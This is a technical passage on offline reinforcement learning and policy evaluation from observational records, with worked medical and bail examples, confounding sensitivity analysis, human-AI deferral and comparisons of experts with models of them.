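
Suppose one more stable patient got a third drug at the second step. The drug cures only 30% of stable patients, but this patient recovered, so its estimated cure rate is 100%. The policy from Q-learning now gives the drug to all stable patients, and the error carries back to the first step, where the policy's estimated value is 90%. The true value is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%, well below what either doctor achieves. A neural network also produces estimates for actions that nobody took, and these can be far too high.

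*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this extrapolation error. A learner that can act in the world would try the third drug, see poor results and correct the estimate, but one limited to fixed data can't test the drug, so the error remains.

They demonstrated the problem on a simulated one-legged robot with three sets of data: a large and varied set from a finished training run, data that another learner collected while it was still training, and a million steps from an expert. In every case a standard algorithm did much worse than the policy that had produced the data. With the second set, both learners used the same algorithm and data, but only one chose the actions. With the expert's data, the algorithm soon learned to choose actions the expert hadn't taken, and its value estimates diverged.

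### Three ways of staying close to the record

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, limits the choice to actions that resemble recorded ones. It uses a model to generate actions that the behaviour policy might plausibly have taken in the current state, adjusts them slightly, and chooses the one with the highest Q-value. In the example, excluding actions with a propensity below 5% would remove the third drug, which one stable patient in 101 received, and keep the right second step, which 20 received. A 25% cut-off would remove both. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many states and each action always has the same result in a given state, the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state.

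*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared existing algorithms on Atari video games and found that they did worse than the single policy that had produced the data. It also introduced a batch-constrained algorithm for choosing from a short list of actions, which did better than all the existing ones.

Conservative Q-learning leaves every action available but lowers the estimates of poorly supported ones. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. Their most common version chooses Q to minimise:

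α E_s[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − E_{a∼behaviour} Q(s, a) ] + ½ E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ]

Here y is the Bellman target and α sets the strength of the penalty. The log-sum-exp term is a smooth stand-in for the highest Q-value in the state, and the term after it is the average value of the actions people took. Minimising their difference pushes down high values in general and pushes up the values of recorded actions. With a separate estimate for each state and action, the solution is:

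Q(s, a) = y − α [ p(a) / e(a | s) − 1 ]

The propensity e is in the denominator, and p(a) is the share of exp Q that belongs to action a. With α = 0.02, the estimated cure rates for stable patients change as follows:

| Second step | Patients | Before penalty | After penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 90% | 88% |
| Wrong | 80 | 60% | 61% |
| Third drug | 1 | 100% | 47% |

The policy goes back to the right second step, and its estimated value is about 80%, just under the true 82%. The estimate for the wrong step rises slightly. This is consistent with the theorem of Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, who prove that a large enough α makes the policy's estimated value a lower bound on its true value, but not necessarily the estimate for every action.

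α is hard to choose, because a strong penalty also lowers the estimated values of good actions that few people took. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce this underestimation by using several recorded steps in each target instead of one, which keeps the estimates closer to the behaviour policy's true value. They report better results than single-step methods on a standard benchmark and a guarantee that the learned policy does no worse than the behaviour policy.

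Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. It fits a state value V(s) to the Q-values of the recorded actions by minimising:

E[ |τ − 1{Q(s, a) < V(s)}| × (Q(s, a) − V(s))² ]

At τ = 0.5 this gives the ordinary mean. A higher τ puts more weight on actions that are better than V(s), so V(s) moves towards the value of the best recorded action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ as setting the degree of optimism within the data. Without the third drug, the value of a stable patient is 66% at τ = 0.5, 81% at τ = 0.9 and 89% at τ = 0.99. Adding the third drug's one lucky patient raises the value at τ = 0.9 by less than a percentage point, but as τ approaches 1, that patient increasingly determines the value.

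The algorithm then fits Q to r + γV(s′) by ordinary least squares. This separate step averages over luck. If the asymmetric weighting applied directly to outcomes, the algorithm would treat a patient's lucky recovery after a bad choice as evidence that a good choice had been available.

The last step clones the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)). At β = 0 this is plain imitation. At β = 10, the policy gives the right second step to about 75% of stable patients, compared with 20% in the record. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods with only one round of improvement over the behaviour policy worked well on simple walking tasks but very poorly in mazes where the learner had to join pieces of different routes. Implicit Q-learning did much better in the mazes.

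### What pessimism guarantees

The theory uses a simplified version of these methods. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, subtract a penalty b(s, a) from each estimated reward before working backwards:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) − b(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

P is the estimated probability of each next state. The penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√n(s, a), where n(s, a) is the number of times action a appears in state s in the record. The penalty is large enough that, with high probability, the estimated value is a lower bound on the true value. A policy can then score well only if it is good and the record contains enough evidence that it is.

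The important quantity in their analysis is a coverage constant, C*, taken from *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021). It is the largest ratio, across all pairs of state and action, of how often the pair occurs under the best policy to how often it occurs in the data. In the two-doctor record, 80% of patients under the combined course are stable and get the right second step, compared with 10% of recorded patients, so C* is 8. Actions that the best policy avoids don't affect C*, so a pessimistic learner needs good evidence about the best course of treatment but not about all the bad ones.

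For tasks whose total reward is at most one, such as cured or not cured, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits on regret are:

| Method | Limit on regret |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | (C* − 1)H + SH/N |
| Pessimistic offline learning | √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N |

S is the number of states and N is the number of recorded decisions. More data shrinks both terms for the pessimistic learner but only the second for cloning, because even a perfect clone repeats the flaws of the policy it copies. A clone that reproduced the two doctors' proportions in every state would cure 55% of patients, 27 percentage points below the best policy, no matter how much data it had.

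### When offline learning should beat cloning

If the record comes from a perfect expert, so that C* = 1, offline reinforcement learning has no general advantage over cloning. Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can beat SH/N, which cloning achieves up to logarithmic factors. Any mistakes come from states that the expert never visited, where the rewards don't help.

The advantage can appear with small departures from that ideal. The starting states may change, as when a hospital begins to admit sicker patients, or the task may have only a few critical decisions. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways but must grip it precisely. Rewards let the learner find out that most approaches are good enough, while a clone is trained to match the expert's movements everywhere.

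Noisy data can be better still, because the record of a somewhat careless expert includes mistakes and recoveries from them, which a perfect expert's record lacks. Under a further coverage condition, Kumar, Hong and colleagues obtain a limit on regret that grows with √H for offline learning from noisy data, where H is the number of decisions in a sequence. The limit for cloning an equal amount of expert data grows with H. Going from 25 decisions to 100 would double the limit for offline learning and quadruple it for cloning.

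Their tests on simulated robot tasks fit this pattern. These are the success rates for conservative Q-learning and cloning with equally large data sets:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Conservative, expert data, untuned | Conservative, expert data, tuned | Conservative, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

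The gain from noisy data is large, but tuning matters too. On the 11 expert data sets reported in detail, untuned conservative Q-learning did worse than cloning on nine. After tuning with the logged data alone, it did better on eight and worse on two, though some of these differences were smaller than the margin of error. An analyst who runs the algorithm with standard settings may well get a worse decision rule than imitation would produce.

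Later theory weakens one of the usual arguments against cloning, that small errors compound over a long sequence. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse cloning that maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions. If the total reward is bounded and one policy applies at all steps, the number of expert records needed doesn't grow with the horizon. The bound of Kumar, Hong and colleagues for expert data agrees with this. If n patients each have H decisions, then N = nH and SH/N becomes S/n. Experts who choose partly at random are harder to imitate in some settings.

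Foster and colleagues measure loss relative to the expert, and compare cloning with methods that can get further advice from the expert, not with offline reinforcement learning. Their result therefore strengthens the case for cloning good decision-makers, but not mediocre ones. The robotics paper *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) makes a similar practical distinction, with offline reinforcement learning suited to large data sets of mixed quality and cloning to small collections of successful demonstrations. Hospital records are usually of mixed quality, though they seldom have the coverage of a robot data set.

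### Valuing a policy over many steps

Inverse propensity weighting extends to sequences by multiplying the weights from every step. Computer scientists call this importance sampling:

V_IS(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Πₜ π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) / e(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) ] Gᵢ

Gᵢ is the total reward in record i, and the product covers all its steps. The method doesn't need the Bellman equation, and if the propensities take the patient's whole history into account, the current state doesn't have to summarize the past completely. But the method uses only records that match the new policy from beginning to end. No patient in the two-doctor record had the combined course, so every weight is zero and the estimated cure rate is 0%, although the true rate is 82%.

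Long sequences cause the same trouble even when overlap is good at each step. Suppose a new policy agrees with the recorded action 80% of the time at every step. It then agrees with every action in only 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, of 20-step records. Out of 1,000 patients, about 12 remain, each with a weight of about 87. One more recovery among them raises the estimated recovery rate by almost nine percentage points.

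This collapse can happen after far fewer decisions when some actions are rare. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied a stroke registry with only two decisions per patient and six possible treatments, the most common of which was 35 times as frequent as the rarest. The effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of the data.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the product of weights. It estimates Q for one fixed policy π in four steps:

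1. Start with any estimate of Q, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded decision, compute the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), using the action that π would take next.
3. Fit a new Q to these targets by regression, and repeat until the estimates settle.
4. Average Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' starting states.

The method arrives at 82% for the combined course by using the second-step cure rates from Doctor 2's patients and the chance of becoming stable from Doctor 1's. It can combine these because it treats all patients in the same state as interchangeable, which requires the state to be complete. Where overlap is poor, the regression has to extrapolate, and errors at later steps carry back to earlier ones.

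A common shortcut is to estimate a policy's value from the Q-function that produced it. This estimate tends to be too high because the policy favors actions whose values the function overestimates, just as the best-scoring of several rules tends to look better than it is. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that these direct estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. He also cites a 2021 study by Tang and Wiens, in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies with a correlation of 0.89, while direct estimates stayed below 0.3. Neither method removes unmeasured confounding, and a reward that mostly reflects how ill patients were at the start can distort both estimates.

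### Tests in simulators

Researchers use simulators, where they can try any action, to find the true value of a learned policy. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* calls such controlled or partly synthetic tests standard practice. Researchers can also use a simulator to approximate the best policy. *POLAR* (2025), which proposes a pessimistic method for treatment sequences, does this by applying dynamic programming to the simulator's rules.

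MedGym is one of the more detailed medical examples. Wang and colleagues fitted neural networks and simplified physiological equations to intensive-care records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and obtained a separate simulator for each patient. They first trained a policy by trial and error inside each simulator. These policies then generated the logged data for offline learning. Results for ten test patients, by a score of organ failure after 96 hours in which lower is better, were:

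| Offline method | Data from the same patient | Data from similar patients | Data from all training patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 7.81 | 7.74 | 9.34 |
| Guarded conservative Q-learning | 5.82 | 7.00 | 7.06 |

The behaviour policy scored 5.16, better than every offline policy. The conservative method came much closer to it than plain Q-learning did. The behaviour policy's lead isn't strong evidence against learning from doctors' records, because that policy was trained on the same patient it treated. It was close to the expert described in the theory, whose decisions leave little room for improvement.

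In a second set of simulators, for dangerously low blood pressure, the conservative policy trained on the patient's own data kept pressure above the safe limit 86% of the time. The policy that had learned by trial and error at the same fixed intervals did so 78% of the time. With ten patients and standard deviations of 20 to 27 points, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Other simulators vary the disease itself. EpiCare, by Hargrave and colleagues, offers 16 treatments and generates a new set of disease stages, symptoms and drug effects for each environment. According to *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), remission earns 64 points, a harmful event loses 64, and each treatment deducts between one and four. The policy that scores best under these rules might not do so if the penalty for harm were doubled. *Hybrid Sequence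 Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) averages results over eight EpiCare environments and cautions that the simulator cannot replace clinical validation.

Robustness is a weakness of these methods. In his Oxford thesis, *Dynamic treatment regime for electronic health record* (2025), Zhiyao Luo tested common algorithms on four simulated clinical tasks with measurement noise, missing data and differences in how patients process drugs. The algorithms performed inconsistently across these conditions. Luo recommends comparing them with supervised learning and simple rules of thumb, which would show whether their extra complexity is justified.

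A simulator fitted to hospital records also reproduces any unmeasured confounding in them, so a policy that is optimal in the simulator can be wrong for real patients. MedGym's pooled data have a related problem, because each behaviour policy suited its own patient and the pooled record omits how the patients differed.

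## When decision-makers knew more than the record shows

Hospital records have the same gap as MedGym's pooled data whenever a doctor acts on information without recording it. The damage can be large even in a one-off decision.

In a hypothetical example, 500 severely ill patients look alike in the record. Half are robust, and 70% of them recover. The other half are frail, and 30% recover. The drug does nothing for either group, but the doctors believe that frail patients tolerate it badly, so they treat 80% of the robust patients and 20% of the frail ones.

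| Patients | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 200 | 140 | 50 | 35 |
| Frail | 50 | 15 | 200 | 60 |
| All, as recorded | 250 | 155 (62%) | 250 | 95 (38%) |

Giving everyone the drug would leave recovery at 50%, the same as before. But an analyst who saw only the last row would credit the drug with a 24-point gain and recommend it for everyone, expecting 62% to recover. The error arises even though overlap is excellent and all three estimators of policy value agree on 62%. More patients would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong number. Even a drug that lowered everyone's chance of recovery by five points would look beneficial, with recorded recovery rates of 57% with treatment and 38% without.

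### Putting a limit on the hidden factor

The record can't reveal how much the doctors knew, but an analyst can ask how much they would have had to know to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. A common version limits how far a hidden factor u can shift the odds of treatment:

1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ

Here e(x) is the propensity estimated from the record and e(x, u) is the true propensity. Γ = 1 means no unmeasured confounding. In the example, the odds of treatment estimated from the record are even, while the true odds are four to one for robust patients and one to four for frail ones, so Γ is 4.

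The limit on the odds also limits the weights in inverse propensity weighting. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, state that if the recorded weight is w, the true weight lies between 1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(w − 1). Each treated patient in the example has a recorded weight of 2, so the true weight is between 1.25 and 5. To find the worst case for "treat everyone", the analyst gives the largest weights to patients who did not recover, while keeping the total at 500. Fifty of these patients then get a weight of 5, and every other treated patient gets 1.25. The 155 patients who recovered have a combined weight of about 194 out of 500, which makes the worst-case recovery rate 38.8%.

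| Γ | Lowest recovery under "treat everyone" | Highest | Worst-case change from current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | +12 points |
| 1.5 | 52.5% | 68.3% | +2.5 points |
| 2 | 46.5% | 71.5% | −3.5 points |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.3% | −11.3 points |

The guaranteed gain disappears at a Γ of about 1.63, well below the doctors' actual Γ. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when its range of possible values is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. But a narrow range is reassuring only if Γ is large enough. At Γ = 1.5, the range excludes the true value of 50%, and the analyst would promise a gain that doesn't exist. An analyst can get a sense of scale for Γ by leaving a recorded factor such as age out of the propensity model and seeing how far the odds move, but this doesn't give an upper limit.

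Kallus and Zhou, in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018), use these limits to choose a rule. They look for the one with the best worst-case gain over a baseline policy π₀:

max over π of min over W of [ V(π; W) − V(π₀; W) ]

W stands for all the sets of weights that Γ allows. The analyst can always keep the baseline, so the chosen rule's worst-case gain is never below zero. If any rule is permissible, the chosen rule treats the kinds of patient for whom every possible effect is favourable, withholds treatment where every possible effect is unfavourable, and follows the baseline where the range of possible effects includes zero. This result follows from a derivation in *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (2018).

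Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, point out that Kallus and Zhou's guarantee covers only baselines that depend on recorded facts, such as "treat no one". The doctors' actual decisions also depended on frailty, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Gao and Yin add a comparison with people's actual results, which are in the record. The last column of the table gives that comparison.

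Maximizing the worst-case outcome can lead to a different choice than maximizing the worst-case gain over current practice. At Γ = 4, the lowest possible recovery rate is 38.8% if everyone gets the drug and 23.8% if no one does, so treating everyone seems to be the more cautious of those two options. Current practice has a known recovery rate of 50%, and a hospital that wants to avoid doing worse than it does now would keep it. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) distinguishes the two criteria, which agree when there is no unmeasured confounding.

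Kallus and Zhou tested their method on the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a clinical trial at the same time. They learned rules from the observational records and evaluated them on the trial, where hidden factors couldn't influence who got treatment. Across a range of possible treatment effects, their robust method could improve on the baseline where ordinary learning did harm.

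Unrecorded information is harder to guard against when decisions are made in sequence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes methods that apply the limit on the odds, Γ, at every step. Suppose each of ten steps has a recorded propensity of 50% and Γ is only 1.5. Each weight can then be between 0.83 and 1.25 times its recorded value, so the product of all ten can be between 0.16 and 9.3 times the recorded product. This range doesn't include any error from unrecorded severity that affects the reward.

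### A bail rule that judges could apply in their heads

*Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) uses a sensitivity analysis to check a rule for bail decisions. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return or to set bail. In the jurisdiction studied, the only legally relevant risk was that the defendant would miss court. The data covered 165,000 non-violent cases from 2010 to 2015. Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of these missed a court date. Among those given bail, 9% missed one, partly because more than half of them stayed in jail.

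Their method is called "select, regress and round". Software selects a few facts that predict missed court dates, a logistic regression gives each a weight, and the analyst rescales the weights and rounds them to whole numbers between −3 and 3. The first version used five facts, including unstable housing, which could have counted against poorer defendants. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, Jung and colleagues kept only two:

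| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

The rule releases anyone with three points or fewer. That includes everyone who has never missed a court date, people over 30 who have missed one, and people over 50 who have missed more than one.

Jung and colleagues built the rule on a third of the cases, fitted an outcome model to another third and evaluated the rule on the rest. They used the recorded outcome where the judge had done what the rule recommends, and the model's prediction elsewhere. By this estimate, the rule would release 79% of defendants, and 13.0% of all defendants would miss court, compared with 13.3% under the judges. A third fewer people would face bail. Rules based on all 64 recorded facts did little better. There was much inconsistency for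 a rule to remove, since individual judges' release rates ranged from about half to more than 90%.

A judge may set bail because they sense in the courtroom that a defendant won't come back. The model would then underestimate the risk of releasing such people. To see how much this could matter, Jung and colleagues assumed an unrecorded yes-or-no trait that changes both the odds of release and the odds of missing court. If the trait could double or halve the odds, the estimated share who miss court typically varied by half a percentage point. If it could triple them, the share varied by about one point.

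That could overturn the claim that the rule reduces missed appearances, but not the claim that it releases more defendants, which comes from applying the rule to the record and counting. A trait that doubles the odds could be enough to erase the 0.3-point fall in missed appearances. At least a tenth of all defendants would go from bail to release, so the fall would vanish if the model underestimated their rate of missing court by three points. A court might still accept a rise of up to one point in missed appearances in exchange for a third fewer bail orders, so the case for using the rule is stronger than the claim that it improves attendance. Jung and colleagues didn't calculate an exact tipping point. Their tripled odds are also a much weaker effect than the one in the frailty example, where being robust multiplies the odds of treatment by 16 and the odds of recovery by more than five.

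In a second check, they estimated the rule's results separately from each judge's cases. The estimates were all around 12% to 14%, even for judges who agreed with the rule almost 80% of the time and whose cases therefore had mostly recorded outcomes. This is reassuring, but different judges may respond to the same unrecorded cues. A stronger test is possible when cases are assigned to judges almost at random.

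### Using the doctor's choice as evidence

If doctors act on useful things that they don't write down, their choices carry information about the patient. Stensrud and colleagues propose using this information by having the doctor first say what they would do. The rule then uses both this intention and the recorded facts. The best such rule is called superoptimal because it does at least as well as the best rule based on the recorded facts alone.

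Suppose instead that the drug raises the recovery rate from 70% to 90% among robust patients and lowers it from 30% to 20% among frail ones. The doctors choose as before.

| Doctor's intention | Patients | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 250 | 76% | 62% |
| Don't treat | 250 | 34% | 38% |

The doctors are right on average in both rows, so the best rule is to do what they intend, which gives a 57% recovery rate. If their intention is unknown, the best rule is to treat everyone, which gives 55%. A perfectly learned rule would therefore do worse than the doctors.

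The record contains only two of the four rates, 76% and 38%. The others require outside evidence on what would happen if everyone or no one got the drug, for instance from a trial in the same population. If the trial shows 55% recovery with treatment, and the half whom doctors would treat recover at 76%, the other half must recover at:

(55% − 0.5 × 76%) / 0.5 = 34%

As a shortcut, the analyst can also decide whether to trust doctors who want to treat by comparing current practice (57%) with treating no one (50%). The two policies differ only for patients whom the doctors would treat, so if current practice is better, those decisions are right on average. To check decisions not to treat, the analyst compares current practice with treating everyone (55%).

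The gain over the doctors comes from patients about whom they have no useful private knowledge. If the hospital also has the 500 mild patients from the two-doctor example, the best rule ignores the doctor's intention for them and never treats:

| Policy | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 57% | 84.4% | 70.7% |
| Best rule using severity | 55% | 90% | 72.5% |
| Best rule using severity and intention | 57% | 90% | 73.5% |

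Sometimes the best rule is to do the opposite of what the doctor intends. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the 19th-century physician who noticed that women sent to elite teaching wards because of expected complications died more often of childbed fever. Doctors came to them from autopsies with unwashed hands, so the women would have been safer elsewhere.

The guarantee has a short proof. "Always do what the doctor intends" and "always follow the fixed rule" are both among the rules that can use the intention, so the best such rule can't be worse than either. To rely on this in a hospital, however, several things must hold:

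- Consistency and overlap hold in the record.
- The analyst knows the average outcome of each action for each kind of patient. A confounded record can't supply this by itself. One solution is a trial that randomly assigns patients to treatment, no treatment or the doctor's choice.
- Doctors say what they really would have done.
- They go on forming their intentions in the same way.

If there is no unmeasured confounding, knowing what the doctor intended to do adds no useful information to the record for choosing a treatment. A doctor who claims to know better than a rule learned under that assumption is therefore disputing the assumption.

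Stensrud and colleagues applied the method to 13,011 patients referred for intensive care at 48 British hospitals. The decision was whether to admit them within four hours. They used bed occupancy as an instrument, assuming that a full unit affects survival only through admission. The estimates of seven-day survival were:

| Policy | Survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 86% | 85–86% |
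| Best rule using age, sex and organ-failure score | 93% | 40–100% |
| The same, plus the doctor's intention | 97% | 77–100% |
| The same, plus bed occupancy | 98% | 77–100% |

Occupancy can help because a doctor who admits a patient on a busy day probably sees more danger than one who does so on a quiet day. But an overcrowded unit might also give worse care, which would make occupancy a less valid instrument. The intervals for all three rules extend well below 86%, so the data don't show that any of them would save lives.

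### Learning when to leave a case to a person

Asking a doctor about every patient takes time. Learned deferral divides up the cases instead, with a router that sends each one either to a person or to an algorithm. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, train both from logged data by maximising:

(1/n) Σ [ d(Xᵢ)(Yᵢ − C) + (1 − d(Xᵢ)) π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) Yᵢ / e(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) ]

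The router sends a case to a person with probability d(X), and C is the cost of that person's time. The first part of the objective, which covers cases sent to people, needs no weighting because the record already contains the outcomes of human decisions. The second part estimates the value of the algorithm's policy π by inverse propensity weighting. Training the router and the algorithm together lets the algorithm specialise in the cases it will handle, which is useful when it is too simple to do well on all of them. This version assumes no unmeasured confounding, so it rules out the private knowledge that might be the best reason to ask a person.

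A later paper, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, tested the idea on sentences from biomedical journals that five people had labelled. A correct label earned one point. The right answers were known, so it was possible to score choices that nobody had made. These are the total rewards on the test cases:

| Cost per human decision | People alone | Algorithm alone | Trained together |
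|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 237.5 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 |
| 0.5 | 100.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 |

When human time had no cost, the combined system only matched the people. Its lead was within the margin of error at a cost of 0.05 and clear at 0.1. The experiment is good evidence that deferral can save people's time, but it doesn't show that the system makes better decisions than people do when their time has no cost.

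Gao and Yin drop the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. They judge the algorithm by its worst-case result under Γ and the people by their recorded results. In the example where the drug helps robust patients, the recovery rate estimated from the record is 76% if all severe patients are treated. With Γ = 4, the worst case is 47.5%, below the doctors' 57%, so the router sends severe patients to the doctors without needing a trial.

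Good rules can fail the same test. For mild patients, the worst case for "never treat" at Γ = 4 is 73%, below the doctors' 84.4%, so the router sends them to the doctors too and the hospital gains nothing. Lowering Γ for everyone doesn't solve this. Between about 2 and 2.6, the router would make the wrong choice for both groups, leaving mild patients to the doctors and severe ones to the algorithm. Gao and Yin allow a different Γ for each decision-maker, but this hospital needs a different one for each kind of patient.

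Gao and Yin tested the method on loan applications and stroke patients with three simulated decision-makers, one of whom had much more private information than the others. Deferral did best when Γ matched the simulation, and it still beat a policy of never treating when Γ was too high. In a fully synthetic test, setting Γ too low brought no improvement, and a cautious algorithm working alone almost never did better than the simulated people. The simulated people were given private information about which action would turn out better, so the tests show that the method can exploit such knowledge, but not how often real doctors and loan officers have it. Gao and Yin also used real annotators' labels, but created the confounding themselves by deleting some of the records.

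### When people respond to the rule

The guarantee that these rules can't do worse than people compares them with the choices people made in the record. For superoptimal rules, the guarantee applies to the true best rule, and a rule estimated from limited data can do worse than people did. Gao and Yin's guarantee holds with high probability in large samples if Γ is large enough and the worst-case estimate shows a gain.

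People may choose differently once a rule is in place. Suppose the hospital's rule is to follow the doctors' intentions for severe patients, and the doctors become less careful because they expect the system to catch their mistakes. If they now treat half of the robust patients and half of the frail ones, recovery falls from 57% to 52.5%, which is lower than the doctors achieved before and lower than treating everyone would achieve.

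Rules that reverse people's choices carry a greater risk. Suppose doctors were mistaken about which patients to treat, so they treated 20% of robust patients and 80% of frail ones, and 48% recovered. The superoptimal rule would reverse their intended choices and raise recovery to 57%. But if the doctors read the study and corrected their mistake, a rule that still reversed their choices would return recovery to 48%, whereas following their corrected choices would give 57%.

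Stensrud and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They expect doctors to keep choices that a study confirms and change those it contradicts. As one remedy, they suggest asking doctors what they would have done before hearing the results, although that may be hard to reconstruct. A fixed rule based on recorded facts avoids this difficulty because its value doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, but relying on it still assumes that future patients will respond like past ones.

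People may also stop forming intentions. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) observes that someone who can't act on a preference has little reason to state it or even think about it. For sequences of decisions, the paper proposes letting people choose treatments as usual up to a certain point, after which an algorithm takes over and uses their earlier choices as evidence. Those choices are real decisions, so nobody has to answer a hypothetical question.

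Deferral has a similar weakness. The first version by Gao and colleagues assumes that the same people will decide future cases, but the router also changes which cases they see. Doctors who used to treat a mixture of patients might get only the severe ones, and the record doesn't show how well they would do with that workload. A rule's guarantee also generally no longer holds if staff override the rule, as they often can in practice. Stensrud and colleagues recommend testing whether doctors decide better with a rule's advice through experiments that record the doctors' intentions before and after they see it.

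## When copying many people beats the people copied

Learning from outcomes needs more data and stronger assumptions than imitation, so it should produce better decisions to be worth using. But imitation can be hard to beat, because a model that copies people's decisions is sometimes more accurate than the people it copies.

### Models of a single expert

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 psychiatric patients seemed from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the ratings from the 11 scores. He used the patients' diagnoses only afterwards, to compare the accuracy of the psychologists and their models.

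The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model's predictions. Of the 29 psychologists, 25 were less accurate than their models. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

The gain is small, and a formula shows where it comes from:

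r_person = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

r_model = G × R_e

R_e measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis, and R_s measures how well a linear formula predicts the person's ratings. G is the agreement between those two formulas. C is the correlation between what each formula misses, so it is positive if the person picks up real patterns that no linear formula can capture. With the typical psychologist's figures, the model gains 0.072 by being perfectly consistent and loses 0.046 by missing such patterns. The psychologists did pick up some of these patterns, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than the patterns raised it.

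It is tempting to conclude that the model extracts an expert's wisdom and discards the noise. Nine years later, Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared models of judges with formulas whose weights were random, except that each fact counted in the right direction. These are the average correlations with the true answers in five studies:

| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
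|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, and equal weights did better in every study. The experts' useful knowledge was mostly about which facts matter and in which direction. Any formula that added up those facts consistently could outperform the experts.

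Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, and the models of them were right about 72%. But when Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some very skewed financial ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers they copied. A model can therefore predict less accurately than the person it copies just because the analyst chose the wrong form for the model.

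In these studies the predictions didn't affect the outcomes. A model of doctors' treatment choices or bail judges' decisions is harder to evaluate because those decisions do affect outcomes.

### The arithmetic of voting

A model of one person averages out that person's inconsistency. Copying many people can also average out differences between them. Suppose three judges decide a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

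0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If each judge is right only 40% of the time on some type of case, the same calculation gives 35.2%. More judges make both effects stronger:

| Judges voting | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
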